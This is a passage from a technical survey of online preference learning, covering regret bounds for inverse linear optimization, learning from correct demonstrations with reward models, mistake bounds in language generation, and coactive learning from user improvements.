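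The same paper proves the first horizon-free bound for this problem. The learner guesses the centre of the *John ellipsoid*, the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the candidate set. The proof considers thickenings of size 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, all at once. Rounds with a loss proportional to r reduce the volume at a thickness proportional to r. The number of these rounds grows only like log(1/r), while the loss in each one shrinks with r, so the total loss over all sizes is finite.

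However, the bound grows very quickly with d. The proof guarantees only that each cut removes about 1/(20dᵈ) of the volume at the relevant thickness, and the final bound is of order d²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, or exp(d log d) in the usual shorthand. For d = 10 that is 10²², before constants. Gollapudi and colleagues had no matching lower bound, so the method may do much better than the proof guarantees.

These methods were also slow because they had to store up to T cuts. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimated that the centroid method needs at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round. With ten weights and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10¹⁷ operations for one recommendation.

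The *online Newton step* replaces the candidate set with a d × d matrix that records how much feedback the learner has had in each direction, and it takes shorter steps in directions with a lot of feedback. Its bound has the same order, d log T, and it needs about d² operations per round plus a projection. The log T factor was the one problem it left open.

### A metric in place of the candidate set

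Dewasurendra removed log T in August 2026 with the weighted vote over sample vectors described above, but that method's computation grows exponentially with d. A month later, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same order with about d² operations per round. Its algorithm keeps an estimate pₜ and a matrix Hₜ, called the *metric* because it defines how distance is measured. Hₜ starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance, and the algorithm stretches it in every direction in which feedback arrives. After receiving the answer vₜ, the algorithm takes three steps.

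1. It computes sₜ = √(vₜᵀHₜ⁻¹vₜ). This number is 1 in a completely new direction and shrinks as feedback in that direction accumulates.
2. It stretches the metric: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (τ/sₜ)·vₜvₜᵀ.
3. It moves the estimate: pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + α·Hₜ₊₁⁻¹vₜ.

The estimate thus moves further in new directions than in familiar ones. The constants are τ = 1/(6d) and α = ρ/(2√3·d), where ρ is the maximum length of u. The proof tracks the distance from the estimate to u. It can't track the shrinking volume of a candidate set, because the algorithm never rules out any utility vector.

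#### The distance argument

Let Dₜ be the distance from pₜ to u in the current metric, so that Dₜ² = (pₜ − u)ᵀHₜ(pₜ − u). Three things happen to Dₜ² in a round:

- Moving towards u lowers it by 2αrₜ.
- The length of the step adds at most α²sₜ².
- Stretching the metric adds (τ/sₜ)·rₜ², because the same gap now counts for more.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives rₜ ≤ Dₜsₜ, so the stretch adds at most τDₜrₜ. The constants keep τDₜ at or below α throughout the run. Hence the stretch uses up at most half of the gain from moving:

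Dₜ₊₁² ≤ Dₜ² − αrₜ + α²sₜ².

Adding up all rounds, and using the fact that D₁ is at most ρ, gives

α·Σrₜ ≤ ρ² + α²·Σsₜ².

What remains is to show that Σsₜ² stays finite in an endless run.

#### The trace in place of the log-determinant

Earlier proofs bounded the sum Σsₜ² with the logarithm of the determinant of Hₜ, which grows like d log T. Cai and colleagues instead use the trace of Hₜ^(−1/2). If h₁, …, h_d are the stretch factors along the d main axes of the metric, this trace is 1/√h₁ + … + 1/√h_d. The trace starts at d, never becomes negative, and falls by at least (τ/4)·sₜ² each round. Therefore Σsₜ² ≤ 4d/τ = 24d² for a run of any length.

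With these constants, α²·24d² equals 2ρ². So α·Σrₜ ≤ 3ρ², and the total loss in the game is at most 3ρ²/α = 6√3·dρ, or about 10.4·dρ. Since ρ = 1 in the recommendation problem, the reduction gives a total regret of at most 20.8·d.

The proof also depends on dividing by sₜ in step 2, which makes the stretches larger when a direction is already familiar. For example, with a single weight, the metric is a number h and sₜ² = 1/h. If τ = 1/6, the update without the division is h + τ, and Σsₜ² reaches 31 after a thousand rounds and 73 after a million, and it keeps growing. With the division, the update is h + τ√h, and the sum levels off at about 13.

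Cai and colleagues report that Cogentic, a framework of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found this proof of the main result with no human involvement after the initial prompt. The researchers then checked the proof and extended its applications.

### From d to √d

No learner can guarantee a total loss below √d in this setting, so a gap of a factor of √d remained. Sakaue closed this gap later in September 2026 with a learner that doesn't estimate u. In each round, the learner uses its current scores for every pair of options to find, by linear programming, a lottery that no single option beats on average according to those scores. It draws its recommendation from this lottery, then updates the scores using the human's choice.

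The scores combine comparisons at many levels of precision. Finer levels need many more parameters but get less weight, and the largest contribution to the regret, of order √d, comes from an intermediate level.

Sakaue's result settles how the optimal loss grows with d, but it is not a usable guarantee. The expected regret is at most 2²¹·√d, about two million times √d, and Sakaue did not try to reduce the constant. This bound is smaller than Cai and colleagues' 20.8·d only if there are more than ten billion weights. The method is also not known to run in polynomial time.

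#### Stretches that the algorithm can undo

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues reached the same order with a fast, deterministic method that changes one feature of the variable-metric algorithm. In Cai and colleagues' version, each stretch is permanent, and so is the increase it causes in the measured distance to u. Limiting these increases requires τ to be as small as 1/(6d) and the steps to be correspondingly short. Gupta and colleagues use much heavier stretches, with weight 1/(8sₜ²), but revoke them when they are out of date.

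Each stretch applies only while the estimate stays within a distance of 4αsₜ², measured along vₜ, from the point where the algorithm added the stretch. When the estimate reaches that distance, the algorithm removes the stretch from the metric and completes the step under the new metric.

Without this rule, heavy stretches could stall the estimate far from u. Suppose d = 100, u lies at distance 1 from the starting point, and every answer points directly at u. If heavy stretches were permanent, each step would be 8/9 as long as the one before. The first step has length α = 1/(3√d) = 1/30, so all the steps together would cover at most 0.3. The estimate would stay at least 0.7 short of u and lose at least 0.7 in every round. With revocation, the algorithm drops each stretch once the estimate has moved on, so a run of identical answers doesn't stall its progress.

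Making a stretch raises the squared distance to u by an amount that depends on the estimate's current position, and revoking it lowers the squared distance by the corresponding amount at the new position. The terms quadratic in rₜ cancel. The remaining terms offset at most half of the gain from moving, and a revoked stretch also offsets the α²sₜ² term from its own step.

Only the stretches that the algorithm never revokes contribute to the loss bound. For these, the trace of the inverse metric gives Σsₜ² ≤ 9d. With α = ρ/(3√d), the total loss in the game is at most (51/8)·ρ√d, and the reduction doubles this to 12.75·√d for recommendations.

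This proof also came from an AI system. Colosseum, a set of agents built on Gemini 4, produced it from start to finish. The proof checker Lean has verified all the results in the paper.

The following table lists the bounds in order of publication. The last column leaves out the work of finding the best option under a given estimate.

| Published | Source | Order of the bound on total loss | Horizon-free | Operations per round |
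|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Bärmann and colleagues | √T | no | d, plus a projection |
| 2021 | Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ log T | no | polynomial in d and T |
| 2021 | Gollapudi and colleagues, centroid | d log T | no | polynomial in d and T |
| 2021 | Gollapudi and colleagues, John ellipsoid | exp(d log d) | yes | polynomial in d and T |
| 2025 | Sakaue and colleagues | d log T | no | d², plus a projection |
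| August 2026 | Dewasurendra | d | yes | exponential in d |
| September 2026 | Cai and colleagues | d | yes | d² |
| September 2026 | Sakaue | √d, in expectation | yes | no polynomial limit known |
| October 2026 | Gupta and colleagues | √d | yes | d² log T on average, in a variant |

In November 2026, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) extended revocation to general convex losses and to other ranges of weights. If no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1, like the traveller's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the regret is only of order log d.

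In the same month, Cosson, Fusco and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Search and Bilateral Trade with a Trace-Square-Root Potential*, used a related trace argument for the number-guessing problem mentioned earlier, where each answer is "too high" or "too low". They lowered the regret from order d log d to order √d.

### What the bound allows with 100 weights

For d = 100, Gupta and colleagues' bound is 12.75 × 10 = 127.5, so a learner loses no more than that in total, even if it runs forever. At most 1,275 of its recommendations can fall short by more than 0.1, and at most 127 by more than 1. Cai and colleagues' bound for the same case is 2,078. Plain gradient descent has the lowest bound of the three for about the first 4,000 rounds, while 2√T is below 127.5.

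Whether a shortfall of 0.1 is small depends on the weights. If u has length 1 and all 100 weights are equal, each weight is 0.1. If two options differ only in that one scores 1 on some feature and the other scores 0, choosing the wrong one produces a shortfall of exactly 0.1. An error of this size can therefore mean that the learner has completely ignored one of the 100 features. A system that makes ten recommendations a day could make such an error every time for its first four months and still stay within the bound.

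### Adding a known task reward

The previous section's comparison with the ellipsoid method applied Gupta and colleagues' bound to repeated inverse reinforcement learning. This use of the bound needs checking, because the human in Amin and colleagues' model maximises θ + R, where θ is the hidden utility vector and R is a known task reward.

The reduction survives this change. Let the learner choose the option that is best under pₜ + R. Then (θ + R)·δₜ ≥ 0, because the human prefers their own choice, and (pₜ + R)·δₜ ≤ 0, because the learner preferred the other one. Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels R on the left:

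(θ − pₜ)·δₜ ≥ (θ + R)·δₜ.

The right-hand side is the full loss, including the task reward, so the direction of δₜ is still a legal answer in the guessing game, and the regret is still at most twice the loss in the game.

In the parking example, δ was (−1, 0.81), θ was (−0.5, 0) and the estimate was zero. The left-hand side is 0.5 and the loss is 0.31. The difference of 0.19 is the margin by which R favoured squeezing in.

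Gupta and colleagues state their theorem without a task reward, so the limit of 12.75·d/ε mistakes in the previous section is an inference from their proof, not a published result.

For policies, the limit falls to about 9.02·d/ε, because the entries of an occupancy vector are never negative and add up to at most 1, so two such vectors are at most √2 apart rather than 2. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit falls from 1,275 mistakes to 902, which is below the ellipsoid method's 1,065. With d = 100 and the same ε, it falls from 12,750 to 9,016.

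For policies with 100 weights, the ellipsoid method still gives the tighter bound if ε is below about 0.005. But that bound holds only for the tolerance at which the human reports mistakes, and it doesn't limit losses below that tolerance. If the learner sees the human's choice in every round, Gupta and colleagues' bound covers every ε at once, and the small losses as well.

### Endless small errors, and when they stop

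The total loss can be finite even if the learner makes infinitely many errors. If the learner's estimate points in even a slightly different direction from u, there are two options that the estimate and the human rank in opposite order, and an adversary can offer those two. The resulting error adds little loss, at most 0.035 if the angle between the two directions is 1°, and the loss shrinks with the angle.

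But when weights can take any value, a finite number of choices never determines the direction exactly, so the adversary can always find another such pair. This matters if every wrong recommendation adds a fixed loss, for instance because a person has to correct it.

To guarantee finitely many mistakes, Kitaoka assumes a margin γ. This margin always exists if all features are whole numbers within a fixed range and the best option is always unique. Only finitely many differences between two options are then possible. The human's weights give a positive value to each difference between the best option and another one, and because there are finitely many such values, the smallest is positive.

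That smallest number may be tiny under the human's own weights, so Kitaoka allows *any* weights that lead to the same choices. Suppose an assistant packs a suitcase every week. There are ten possible items, some are in the laundry, and the traveller always takes five of the rest. The traveller's choices depend only on how they rank the ten items. If they value two items almost equally, the true margin is tiny, but evenly spaced weights in the same order lead to the same suitcases. If the vector of weights has length 1, the spacing, and therefore the margin, can be as large as 0.11.

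Let K be the number of mistakes. The online Newton step changes its estimate only after a mistake, so its regret bound grows with log K instead of log T. This bound also holds with the evenly spaced weights in place of u, and under those weights every mistake adds at least γ to the total. Hence γK is at most a constant times d log K. Since K grows faster than log K, this inequality can hold only up to some finite K, so the mistakes must eventually stop.

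For the suitcase, Kitaoka's formula gives a limit of about 5,600 mistakes. Gupta and colleagues' theorem also holds when the hidden point is the evenly spaced weights, and combining it with the margin lowers the limit to 579, although neither paper draws this conclusion.

Even that limit is far from the best possible. There are 3,628,800 rankings of ten items, so the halving algorithm would make at most 21 mistakes. However, it has to keep track of every ranking, which is feasible for ten items but not for thirty. The larger limits come from a method that stores only a list of weights and a matrix.

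The suitcase example is favourable because only the order of the weights matters. In general, the guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with d and also depends on the range of the features. The theorem covers flights described by price in whole cents, duration in whole minutes and number of stops, as long as the traveller is never indifferent between two best flights. But if prices can vary by $2,000 and durations by a day, the guaranteed margin is about 6 × 10⁻¹², and even the smaller of the two limits exceeds 10¹⁷ mistakes. For such options, a useful limit on the number of mistakes still requires a tolerance ε.

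## Richer reward models and questions with many right answers

A weighted sum can score a flight, but it describes poorly what makes an email good. Suppose an assistant drafts replies for one person. An invitation has thousands of acceptable replies, short or long, formal or friendly. The person writes and sends one of them. The assistant sees that reply but doesn't find out whether its own draft would also have been acceptable.

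Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of feedback in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. They replace the utility vector with a *reward model*, a function that scores any answer to any question. The function can have any form, including a neural network. In the simplest case, the score is 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if not. The learner starts with a list of N reward models, and realizability now means that one of them is the person's own. In each round, the learner answers a question and then sees one answer the person accepts. The learner makes a mistake if the person would not accept its answer. The theory assumes nothing about which acceptable answer the person shows.

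### Why copying the demonstrator can fail

Developers usually train language models on demonstrations by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the model that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. The model learns both what the demonstrator counts as a good answer and how they choose among good answers. This works if the demonstrator's habits belong to a small, known set of policies, and the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of demonstrations. The condition on habits is strong, because describing how a particular student writes proofs, for example, is much harder than describing what makes a proof correct.

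If we assume only that the list of reward models is small, maximum likelihood can fail even with two models. Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B. One reward model accepts only A, and the other accepts both. The person accepts only A, so every demonstration is A, which is consistent with both models. If the learner may use any policy whose answers are all acceptable under one of the models, a policy that answers A to the demonstrated questions and B to new ones explains the data as well as one that always answers A. When nearly every question is new, the learner can be wrong nearly every time.

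One repair is to allow only one policy per reward model, the one that picks evenly among all the answers the model accepts. The learner then selects the stricter model and answers A, but favoring strict models can also lead to errors. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, and the person accepts 11 of them but always demonstrates the same one. A rival model accepts that answer and the nine that the person rejects. The rival's policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/10, while the true model's policy gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival, and nine in ten of the learner's answers are bad, however many demonstrations it gets.

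Both examples are artificial, and in the second one the learner could repeat the answer it has seen. The examples prove that a short list of reward models is not enough to make maximum likelihood safe, but not that maximum likelihood usually fails for language models.

### A weighted vote over reward models

The halving algorithm's majority vote also does badly here. Its cap on errors relied on each candidate picking a single flight. If candidates can accept several answers, the person's answer may have almost as many votes as the learner's, so seeing it may rule out very few candidates.

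For example, suppose there are 1,024 reward models and each question has two possible answers. Every model except the person's accepts the first answer, and all but two accept the second. The first answer has one more vote, so the learner gives it and is wrong. The person shows the second answer, which eliminates only the two models that reject it. If a different pair rejects the second answer to each new question, the learner makes 511 mistakes before the pairs run out.

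Joshi and colleagues fix this with weights.

1. Give every reward model a weight of 1.
2. Choose the answer whose supporters, the models that accept it, have the largest total weight.
3. When the person shows an answer, delete every model that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of every model that accepts the person's answer but rejects the learner's.

The learner carries out step 4 even if its own answer was good, because it cannot tell.

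The total weight never grows, because step 3 removes at least as much as step 4 adds. Step 4 adds the weight of the models that accept the person's answer but not the learner's. Step 3 removes at least the weight of the models that accept the learner's answer but not the person's, which is at least as large because the learner's answer had the most support.

The person's own model is never eliminated, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the total weight of at most N. So the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 10 for 1,024 models. In the example with the pairs, it makes at most two.

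Offering several drafts lowers the cap on mistakes further. If the assistant shows k drafts and a round counts as a mistake only when all of them are bad, a version of the same method makes at most log₂ N / log₂(k + 1) mistakes, where N is the number of models. With three drafts and 1,024 models, the limit is 5 mistakes.

### Multiscale reward hedging

If the reward models form a continuum, N is infinite and the cap disappears. Joshi and colleagues left this case open. Dewasurendra solved it with *multiscale reward hedging*, the method behind the August 2026 bound for linear preferences.

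The method works with an answer's *gap*, which is the best available score minus the answer's own score under the same reward model. Two reward models with the same gaps always have the same best answers, even if one scores every answer to some question ten points higher. Suppose gaps lie between 0 and 1. The learner's loss is the gap of its answer under the person's reward model.

One could pick a finite sample of reward models, so that every possible model has gaps within ε of those of a sampled model, and decide by a vote among them. This limits the number of rounds with a loss above 2ε, but each remaining round can still have a loss of up to 2ε, so the total loss keeps growing. A smaller ε reduces the loss in those rounds but requires a larger sample, and with d weights the best choice of ε still gives a total loss of order d log T. Dewasurendra avoids this tradeoff by using every value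 of ε at once.

1. For each scale j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, choose a sample of Nⱼ reward models such that every possible model has gaps within 2⁻ʲ⁻¹ of a sampled one.
2. Turn each sampled model into a tolerant test. An answer passes if its gap under that model is at most 2⁻ʲ⁻¹.
3. Give each test at scale j a starting weight of 2⁻ʲ/Nⱼ, so that all tests at all scales together weigh 1.
4. Choose the answer that maximises the total weight of the tests it passes.
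5. When the person shows an answer, delete every test that this answer fails. Double the weight of every test that it passes and the learner's answer fails.

The first of two lemmas is that the total weight never grows, for the same reason as before. This requires a single vote across all scales, because separate votes at each scale could have different winners, and the learner can give only one answer.

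The second lemma is that every scale has one test that survives forever and whose weight doubles after each sufficiently large loss. At scale 3, some sampled model has gaps within 1/16 of the true ones, and an answer passes the corresponding test if its gap under that model is at most 1/16. The person's answer has a true gap of 0, so it always passes. If the learner's answer passes too, its true gap is at most 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. So whenever the loss exceeds 1/8, the learner's answer fails and the test's weight doubles. At scale j, the loss threshold is 2⁻ʲ.

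The surviving test starts with a weight of 2⁻ʲ/Nⱼ and can never outweigh the total of 1. This proves the limit given earlier for this method: at most

log₂ Nⱼ + j

rounds have a loss above 2⁻ʲ, and this holds for every j at once. For linear preferences with ten weights, the limits are:

| Loss above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds, at most | 36 | 47 | 58 | 69 | 135 |

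The total loss stays finite because each halving of the size of the loss allows only 11 more rounds. The range of possible losses can be divided into layers, from 1 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 1/4 and so on. The layer that ends at 2⁻ʲ is 2⁻ʲ thick, and only rounds with a loss above 2⁻ʲ contribute to it. The total loss is therefore at most the sum of 2⁻ʲ(log₂ Nⱼ + j) over all j. If a sample of accuracy ε needs at most (A/ε)ᵈ models for some constant A, this sum is at most d(log₂ A + 3) + 2. With ten weights and A = 3, as in the table, the learner loses less than 48 in total, however long it runs.

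The method's generality requires a lot of computation. At scale 4, ten weights can already require 96¹⁰ sampled models, about 7 × 10¹⁹. The method is also not a proper learner, because the answer that wins the vote may not be the best answer under any single reward model.

### The experiments

When only one parameter is unknown, the number of tests grows only linearly with the number of rounds, so the learner can run the full vote. Dewasurendra tested two such cases.

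In the first, the learner had to find a direction in the plane from choices between two options. In each of 512 rounds, an adversary picked the question on which the learner would lose most, from a fixed set close to the true dividing line. With a shared vote among 6,427 tests at nine scales, the average total loss over 12 hidden directions was 2.07, compared with a theoretical limit of 7.67. Learners with a single tolerance of 1/4 or 1/32 lost 88.9 and 21.3, respectively. Choosing the best single tolerance for each direction with hindsight gave a loss of 2.00, so the shared vote did almost as well without hindsight.

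The second experiment used MovieLens 100K, a public set of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Dewasurendra fitted a model that predicts ratings from two numbers per film and two per user, plus fixed corrections. For each of the ten users with the most ratings, he gave the learner everything in the model except the direction of the user's two-number vector. In each of 256 rounds, the learner recommended one of ten films the user had rated, then observed which of the ten the user had rated highest. The fitted model defined the loss. The top-rated film is not always the best one under that model, so the learner used a softer rule that reduces weights instead of deleting tests.

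| Choice of film | Mean total loss | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Multiscale vote | 3.53 | 2.90 |
| Learner with a single estimate of the direction | 7.74 | 5.49 |
| The user's highest-rated film | 14.82 | 13.78 |

The vote did better than the ratings for all ten users, and better than the single-estimate learner for seven of them. It used 4,810 tests per user, and the whole run took 1.6 seconds.

The learner could beat the person's own ratings because the experiment calculated losses from the fitted model rather than from the person's judgments, so realizability held by construction. The experiment shows that the method can handle realistic menus and noisy demonstrations when one number is unknown, but it provides no evidence that people's tastes fit a model this simple.

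### What the bounds allow for neural reward models

Joshi and colleagues point out that a reward model with n weights of 32 bits each can take at most 2³²ⁿ different values, so log₂ N, the cap on mistakes, is at most 32n. For 7 billion weights, that is about 2.2 × 10¹¹ mistakes. A service that gives a billion answers a day could get every one of them wrong for seven months without exceeding the cap. Storing each weight in 8 bits lowers it only to 5.6 × 10¹⁰.

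Dewasurendra's bound for neural networks does not depend on the precision of the weights, but it is no more useful at this size. It covers plain networks of the ReLU type, not the transformers behind language models. If a network has p weights in L layers and no loss exceeds 1, the total loss is at most

p·[log₂(1 + 4BRSᴸ⁻¹√L) + 3] + 2,

where B limits the length of the vector of all weights, R limits the length of the input, and S limits how much a layer can stretch its input. The 3 in the bracket alone contributes 21 billion for a network with 7 billion weights. If each of 32 layers can double the length of its input, the bracket grows by another 31.

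Nor could anyone run the vote directly over so many reward models.

In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) showed that for every N there is a list of length N for which no learner can guarantee fewer than log₂ N mistakes, rounded down. Lowering the cap therefore requires stronger assumptions about the reward models.

One could assume that the reward models have a low effective dimension. The multiscale bound depends on how many reward models differ noticeably in their gaps, and this number can be far smaller than the number of weights suggests. Suppose the score uses a table of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, one for each pairing of a question feature with an answer feature. Without restrictions on the table, the total loss is at most about 4.6 million times the largest possible single loss. If the table has rank 5, so that about 10,000 numbers determine it,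 Dewasurendra's proof lowers the factor to about 62,000. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) proves that a learner can avoid all mistakes, however long the list of reward models, exactly when every question has an answer that all the models accept. Neither result shows that a large trained network has either structure.

A prior that favours the true model would also help. Kleinberg and colleagues let the candidates start with different weights. If all candidates vote from the start and the true one has a share q of the starting weight, the learner makes at most log₂(1/q) mistakes, however many other candidates there are. A share of one in a million allows 19 mistakes. The proof is the same as before, except that the true model starts with a share of q instead of 1/N. But the theorem takes the prior as given. For a language model, one would have to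 show separately that pretraining gives the person's true reward model a share anywhere near that large.

A third approach is to keep a large model fixed and learn only a small *adapter*, a set of extra weights that adjusts the model's scores. Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Dewasurendra states a theorem about adapters, but their bounds count only the unknown weights, so they should apply directly. The cap is 32 million mistakes for an adapter with a million 32-bit weights, and 32,000 for one with 1,000 weights. The bounds require realizability, meaning that some setting of the adapter must reproduce the person's judgements exactly, or very nearly so in the continuous case. This becomes less plausible as the adapter gets smaller.

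### Counting mistakes in language generation

Kleinberg and colleagues developed their prior for a related game, in which a hidden language (an infinite set of valid strings) comes from a known list. In each round, a generator produces a string that has not yet appeared as an example, and then an adversary reveals a new valid string. The generator never receives feedback on whether its own string was valid.

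Earlier work on this game measured when the generator makes its last mistake, which can be late even if it makes few. Suppose two candidate languages share a million strings, and the adversary reveals those first. The generator can also stick to the shared strings, but once they run out it has to guess. Its only mistake may therefore come after a million rounds. For any finite list of N languages, Kleinberg and colleagues' weighted vote makes at most log₂ N mistakes and also makes its last one as early as any method can guarantee.

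With an infinite list, these two goals conflict. With a prior that gives the i-th language a weight of 1/i², a generator makes at most 3·log₂ i + 0.72 mistakes if that language is the true one, or 60 for the millionth. But for some lists, any generator that settles on each language about as early as the best known method must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to i. To settle early on the languages near the top of the list, it has to keep favoring them, so its mistakes add up when the true language is further down.

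Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, asked how the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the number of rounds. A generator that eventually stops making mistakes can still make many over any fixed number of rounds. For example, if each candidate language contains all but finitely many strings, some generator will eventually produce only valid strings, whichever language is true. But after T rounds, every string it has produced may be missing from the true language, so it can make T mistakes.

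They also found a case in which the planned length of a deployment matters. Suppose the strings come in finite blocks of growing size, with at most one invalid string per block. If the number of rounds T is fixed in advance, a generator can pick a block large enough to avoid repeating itself and make at most one mistake. A generator that runs indefinitely uses up one block after another and can make a mistake in each, so no finite cap exists. This difference between fixed and indefinite deployments does not arise in ordinary prediction.

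A generator that never learns whether its strings are valid can make many more mistakes than a learner that gets feedback, and the Littlestone dimension of the class of languages lets us compare the two. If the dimension is 10, a learner that predicts whether given strings are valid, and sees the right label each time, makes at most 10 mistakes, however many rounds there are. For a generator that knows the number of rounds in advance, Li and colleagues' bound is 187 mistakes in a million rounds. In general, their bound for dimension d and T rounds is of order d·log(1 + T/d), and for some classes every generator can be forced to make at least that order of mistakes.

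### When nobody says that the answer was wrong

The email assistant could ask after every draft whether it was acceptable. To determine how much this feedback helps, Pour and colleagues compare a learner that sees only one acceptable answer with one that also finds out whether its own answer was acceptable, and with one that sees all acceptable answers. For each, they determine the exact worst-case number of mistakes under realizability. With a finite list of N reward models, this number is at most log₂ N, even for the learner with the least information.

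Without realizability, the difference is large. Suppose the same question comes up in every round, with three possible answers and three reward models that each reject a different one. The adversary shows one of the three answers at random each time, so the demonstrations carry no information. Suppose the learner gives answer 1 most often, which means in at least a third of the rounds. The adversary can then make answers 2 and 3 the only acceptable ones in every round where it showed either of them, and answer 1 the only acceptable one in the rest. Over 900 rounds, the model that rejects answer 1 is wrong about the acceptable set in about 300, while the learner gives an unacceptable answer in at least 400 on average. Over T rounds, any method that sees only the demonstrations can be forced to make at least T/9 more errors on average than the best model.

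If the learner also finds out whether each of its answers was acceptable, this strategy no longer works, and some method keeps the excess growing more slowly than T. If it sees the complete set of acceptable answers, the expected excess in this example never exceeds log₂ 3, or about 1.6. The general bound for a learner that gets feedback only on its own answers grows with the square root of the number of possible answers. For free text, that number is so large that the bound has no practical value without further assumptions.

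Joshi and colleagues have a guarantee for demonstrations that fit none of the reward models perfectly, under which the learner's answers are judged by whichever model accepts the most demonstrations. Pour and colleagues object that such a model may also accept many bad answers, so a learner can do well by its standard without doing well by the person's. Li and colleagues judge a generator by every candidate language in turn, and they also find that the guarantee can get much worse without a perfect fit. For one class of languages, the generator makes at most two mistakes if the examples fit a candidate, but its excess is at least T/3 if they need not fit any.

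A yes-or-no judgement on each draft would therefore be most valuable when none of the assistant's reward models fits the person. But someone would have to judge every answer, which learning from demonstrations alone avoids.

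## Feedback weaker than the best choice: improvements and comparisons

So far, the human has always shown a best answer, or at least an acceptable one. People often give weaker feedback, such as fixing the worst sentence in a draft, clicking the third search result, or saying which of two answers they prefer. This feedback takes little effort to give, and many systems already record it. How far the earlier guarantees still hold depends on what the learner can assume about it.

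### Coactive learning

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies a learner whose only feedback is improvements on its own choices. If a search engine lists results A, B, C and D and the user clicks B and D, the user would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though that order need not be the best possible one.

Let zₜ be the human's improved version of the recommendation xₜ. The feedback is *α-informative* if

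u·zₜ − u·xₜ ≥ α(u·x*ₜ − u·xₜ) − ξₜ.

Here α (0 < α ≤ 1) is the share of the shortfall that the human makes up. The slack ξₜ ≥ 0 covers rounds in which they make up less. In the first section's flight example, suppose the assistant books C and the traveller switches to B without noticing A. Their utility rises by 0.11 out of a possible 0.17, which makes up 65% of the shortfall. If the assistant books B and the traveller keeps it, they make up none of the shortfall, and with α = 0.65 the slack is 0.04.

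The learner doesn't need to know α or the slack. It starts with the estimate p₁ = 0, recommends the best option under pₜ, and then adds the difference between the two options:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + zₜ − xₜ.

Shivaswamy and Joachims call this the *preference perceptron*. It is the gradient descent of Bärmann and colleagues with zₜ in place of the best option and without the step size. When the estimate starts at zero, a constant step size rescales the estimate without changing which option is best under it.

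The proof compares two facts about the final estimate, again assuming that u and all options have length at most 1.

- The estimate grows slowly. The learner preferred xₜ, so pₜ·(zₜ − xₜ) ≤ 0, and each step adds at most 4 to the squared length of the estimate. After T rounds, its length is at most 2√T.
- The product u·p_{T+1} equals the sum of all the improvements u·(zₜ − xₜ). Since u has length at most 1, this sum cannot exceed the length of the estimate, so it is also at most 2√T.

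By the definition of α-informative feedback, α times the regret is at most the sum of the improvements plus the total slack. Dividing by αT gives

R_T/T ≤ 2/(α√T) + (1/(αT))·Σξₜ.

With no slack, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.02 for α = 1 and at most 0.2 for α = 0.1. The bound also holds for expected regret if the human's feedback achieves the share α only on average. If the learner updates only once every k rounds, the first term of the bound grows by a factor of √k.

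Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no learner can guarantee an average regret of lower order than 1/√T, even if the human always shows the best option. Their adversary introduces a new feature in every round, so earlier feedback never helps, and each error adds 2/√T to the total regret. The proof requires as many features as rounds, so it does not contradict the horizon-free bounds for a fixed number of features.

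Those bounds extend to improvements. If zₜ is at least as good for the human as xₜ, the direction from xₜ to zₜ is still a legal answer in the game of guessing a hidden point, and the regret is at most 1/α times what it was. Without slack, Gupta and colleagues' learner loses at most 12.75·√d/α in total, or 1,275 for d = 100 and α = 0.1. This is an inference from their proof. The bound can fail if the human returns something worse than the offer, because the answer may then be illegal. In that case, the perceptron's bound only gains some slack.

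#### Counting the edits

*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) bounds the human's work instead of the regret. In its main example, a system plans a tour through several places and an expert improves it with small edits, each raising the utility by at least κ. The learner multiplies each perceptron step by Cₜ, the number of edits in that round.

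The proof is almost the same. The squared length of the estimate is at most 4ΣCₜ², while u·p_{T+1} is at least κΣCₜ², so ΣCₜ² ≤ 4/κ². Because Cₜ is a whole number, it is at most Cₜ², so the total number of edits is also at most 4/κ². With κ = 0.1, the expert makes at most 400 edits, regardless of the number of features or how long the system runs.

That holds if the learner always proposes the best plan under its estimate. Finding the best tour is usually intractable. With a solver that finds only local optima, the theorem bounds the number of rounds in which the expert can improve the plan, but not the regret, because an expert who makes only local changes may leave a poor tour unchanged.

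### Clicks, rankings and films

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real clicks reveal improvements, using data from 16 students who had each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved every clicked result to the top of the list and scored the original and new lists using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the user had clicked only the top result or nothing. The clicks were also accurate for students who had unknowingly received the top ten results in reverse order.

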